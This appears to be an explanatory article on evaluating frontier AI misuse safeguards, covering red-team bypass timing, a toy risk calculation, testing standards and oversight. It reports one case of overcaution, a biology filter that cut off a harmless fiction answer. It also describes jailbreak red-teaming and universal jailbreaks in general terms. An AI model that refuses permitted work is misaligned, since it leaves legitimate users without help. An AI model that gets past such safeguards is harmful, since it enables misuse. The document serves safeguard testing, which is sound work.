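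That became harder to sustain in 2025. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that, with suitable tools, Astra can find new flaws in many kinds of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.

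If a model can't help with a weapon, it doesn't matter who uses it or whether someone steals it. A developer that relies on safeguards must also show that attackers can't easily get past them, that they run everywhere the company offers the model, and that nobody is likely to steal the weights. All of this has to stay true after release, while people are trying to bypass the safeguards and steal the weights.

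Stein-Perlman found in 2025 that companies had published uneven evidence that their safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its safeguards at the time, but it has since published its study of probes for Gemini. xAI hadn't explained what its "filters" were. Stein-Perlman considered the companies' security claims even weaker.

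### How to estimate the effort of a bypass

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

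The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and a grader compares each answer with the one the model would give without safeguards. The results are plotted as a curve for each red-teamer, showing the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent.

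Clymer and colleagues would measure the delay from account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. The red-teamers keep their accounts but learn when the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the total for each ban. In a hypothetical example, a red-teamer gets ten answers in 40 hours and would have lost four accounts, each of which takes 15 hours to replace. The total is 100 hours, or ten hours per answer.

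Red-teaming results are useful only if the red-teamers are at least as capable and motivated as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose paying them bonuses for success, replacing contractors who do much worse than the others, and hiring nobody who owns shares in the developer. The red-teamers could also search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a novice might.

### From effort to risk

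The next step is to work out how many attackers the extra effort would stop. The model assumes that time spent getting past safeguards is lost to the rest of the project:

**success with safeguards after (work + evasion time) = success without safeguards after the same work**

The developer then estimates how long attackers would persist, and calculates the harm that the model adds:

**added harm per year = attempts × harm per success × (success rate with the model − success rate with no AI)**

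As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker must spend two extra months getting past the safeguards for each month of useful work. In nine months, the attacker would get only as far as they would have in three months with the unguarded model.

| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded model | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
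| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 20% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 9 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| **Average, weighted by share** | | **0.3%** | **2.5%** | **0.6%** |

In the model, attackers who give up after a month cannot defeat the safeguards, because they get only ten days of useful work and success is assumed to take at least two weeks.

If there are 20 attempts a year, each success kills 1,000 people, and the unguarded model raises the chance of success from 0.3% to 2.5%, the model adds 20 × 1,000 × (2.5% − 0.3%), or 440 expected deaths a year. With safeguards, it adds 60. A developer with a limit of 100 expected deaths a year could release the model with its safeguards but not without them. The calculation can't justify the limit, which is a moral judgement about how much risk a company may impose on other people.

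### Which inputs are guesses

| Input | Value in the example | Where a developer would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | Expert guess |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | Expert guess |
| How long attackers persist | 1, 3 or 9 months | Expert guess |
| Success with no AI | 0.3% on average | Expert guess |
| Success with the unguarded model | 2.5% on average | Expert estimate that draws on capability tests |
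| Time lost to safeguards | 2 months per month of work | Red-team tests, extended to longer periods |

Only the last input comes from testing the safeguards. If attempts and deaths per success were each three times as high as the experts guessed, the estimate would be 540 deaths instead of 60. If they were each a third as high, it would be about seven. So the same red-team results could support a release or rule it out, depending on the other two inputs.

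The most persistent attackers have a particularly large effect on the added harm. If 20% of attackers, rather than 10%, persisted for nine months, and correspondingly fewer gave up after one month, the added harm would rise from 60 to 100. Expert surveys are a weak way to estimate how long such a rare kind of criminal would persist.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. They recommend pessimistic inputs, but warn that too much pessimism would cause false alarms and burden developers needlessly. Even if the inputs are poor, people who disagree about a release can use the calculation to find out whether they disagree about the safeguards or about the attackers.

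Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false. They treat each attempt as independent, but attackers can share a jailbreak. They also assume that attackers keep using the model however much it slows them down. If each month of useful work required eight months of evasion, the nine-month attackers in the example would succeed 1% of the time, compared with 2% without AI. In reality, these attackers would stop using the model, so a developer should use the higher of the two rates.

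### Updating the estimate after release

The developer in the example keeps the red team working after release and recalculates the risk as new jailbreaks appear. If it expects the risk to exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to do the work. But the simulation used example inputs and assumed that the jailbreak would not attract more attackers, which a widely publicised one probably would.

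A month would be much too slow for an attack that takes a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem, and say a case like theirs is hard to make when a few requests can cause great harm. The method therefore suits a long weapons project better than many cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, a developer might have to show that defenders had already repaired the likely targets, which would reduce the harm from each successful attempt.

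### Two sets of recommendations for testing

Clymer and colleagues based their method on the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. The institute recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the planned safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
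3. Gather evidence from red-teaming and other tests, and have third parties produce or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

The steps list what a developer should document but don't set a pass mark. They also leave out protection against theft of the model, which a full safety case would need to cover.

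GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, is more specific. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false-positive rates.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards.
3. Judge the safeguards separately for each major deployment.
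4. Specify how the requirements rise as biological uplift increases within a capability tier.
5. Report how the developer reassesses and updates safeguards after new findings.
6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable.
7. Add other oversight when trusted users face fewer restrictions.

Separate judgements matter because a single verdict on a model can hide very different risks. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one set of weights, and customers exempt from data retention had less monitoring than others.

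The fourth recommendation addresses a weakness of thresholds, which treat every model between two levels alike. In the earlier example, doubling the unguarded model's success rates would triple the added harm, from 60 deaths to 180, even if the safeguards still wasted as much of the attackers' time. A developer that kept the same safeguards until the next threshold would exceed its limit without breaking its own rule.

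GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches a preliminary framework that combines all three into "safeguard levels" that would show which attackers a deployment can withstand.

### Design principles

Developers should define the threat before they choose safeguards, because safeguards that stop a lone novice may barely slow a government. Cyberattacks can cause harm in so many ways that no set of test requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or that resemble harmless work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the others.

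The tests should cover the whole deployed system. The Frontier Model Forum explains that testing each safeguard separately helps locate its weaknesses, while testing the safeguards together can reveal faults in how they interact. One such fault was the software error that kept sending text after Anthropic's classifier had flagged it.

Testers should also be free to adapt their attacks, though a fixed set is still an easy way to identify weak safeguards. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on fixed attacks, under which a model that fails lacks state-of-the-art protection but one that passes may still be insecure. The UK institute succeeded in attacking GPT-5.6, but FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak in it using fixed attacks. This difference is a reason to require both kinds of test.

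A developer that relies on several layers of safeguards should show that they don't fail together. It can run the same attacks against each layer alone and then against all of them combined. If nearly as many attacks get past the combined layers as get past the best single layer, the other layers add very little. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. Safeguards that differ this much are less likely to share a weakness.

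Before release, a developer needs to plan how it will repair its safeguards, because the time available depends on how fast an attacker can do damage. In the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a developer that took four months to respond would have missed the three-month deadline. They suggest practising the response, retraining the safeguards on new jailbreaks every 24 hours, and buying jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay.

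Developers should measure harm to legitimate users as well as robustness to attack, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass any robustness test. False positives can be hard to predict. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's article asked Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and the answer stopped mid-sentence. The commenter guessed that the story's genetically engineered characters had triggered the biology filter. Developers should therefore report false positives separately for groups such as doctors and security engineers.

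A developer should set conditions for withdrawing a model before releasing it. In June 2026 officials improvised and passed on their concerns about Fable 5 through informal channels, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. A plan agreed in advance could specify which findings require a response, who has to confirm them, and how long the developer has to respond. The developer might first restrict the affected feature to verified users, then withdraw the model entirely if the estimated risk stays above the limit.

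Withdrawal conditions should apply to each deployment separately, so that vetted defenders don't automatically lose a tool because of a weakness in a public product, as happened in June. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, so the evidence has to be convincing before release and can't depend on safeguards that users can remove.

### Who should check?

Developers know the most about their own systems, but they lose money if they decide against a release. OpenAI is trying to make its internal decisions more formal. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a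 review before a model moved from research to staff use, and again before release. The September guidelines concern training and include investigations of the model's own misaligned behaviour. Evidence that a model behaves well in training wouldn't show that its safeguards can stop a human attacker.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, can request external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of policy changes. Anthropic still chooses which reviewers to propose.

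Outside testers are more independent but often get limited access, little information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026). Suppose testers need 30 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and are equally likely to find it in any hour. A tester with only ten hours would then find nothing about 72% of the time. A report that testers found no jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes how much time, access and information they had.

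OpenAI began to address this in November by inviting four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors who work on site can examine access controls and monitoring, which testers who see only the model's answers mostly can't, but their access depends on OpenAI's invitation.

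Governments may have intelligence about how many people are attempting attacks and how persistent they are, two of the weakest inputs in the calculation by Clymer and colleagues. They can also require access. But their judgement can be political, and they may have too few skilled staff.

The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic published four commitments that day:

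- to give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for independent testing
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The first two would let officials test what a company plans to deploy. None of the four makes a release depend on the result, but Anthropic also argues that strong regulation should make such rules legally binding on all leading developers equally.

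Some laws already require parts of this. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking their own rules can break the law, though they still choose the thresholds. The European Union's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means.

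The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. It can therefore test a developer's claims about its safeguards instead of relying on the developer's documents.

Three major proposals were before the US Congress in early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model. Officials would then have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, a decision Clymer and colleagues leave to the developer.
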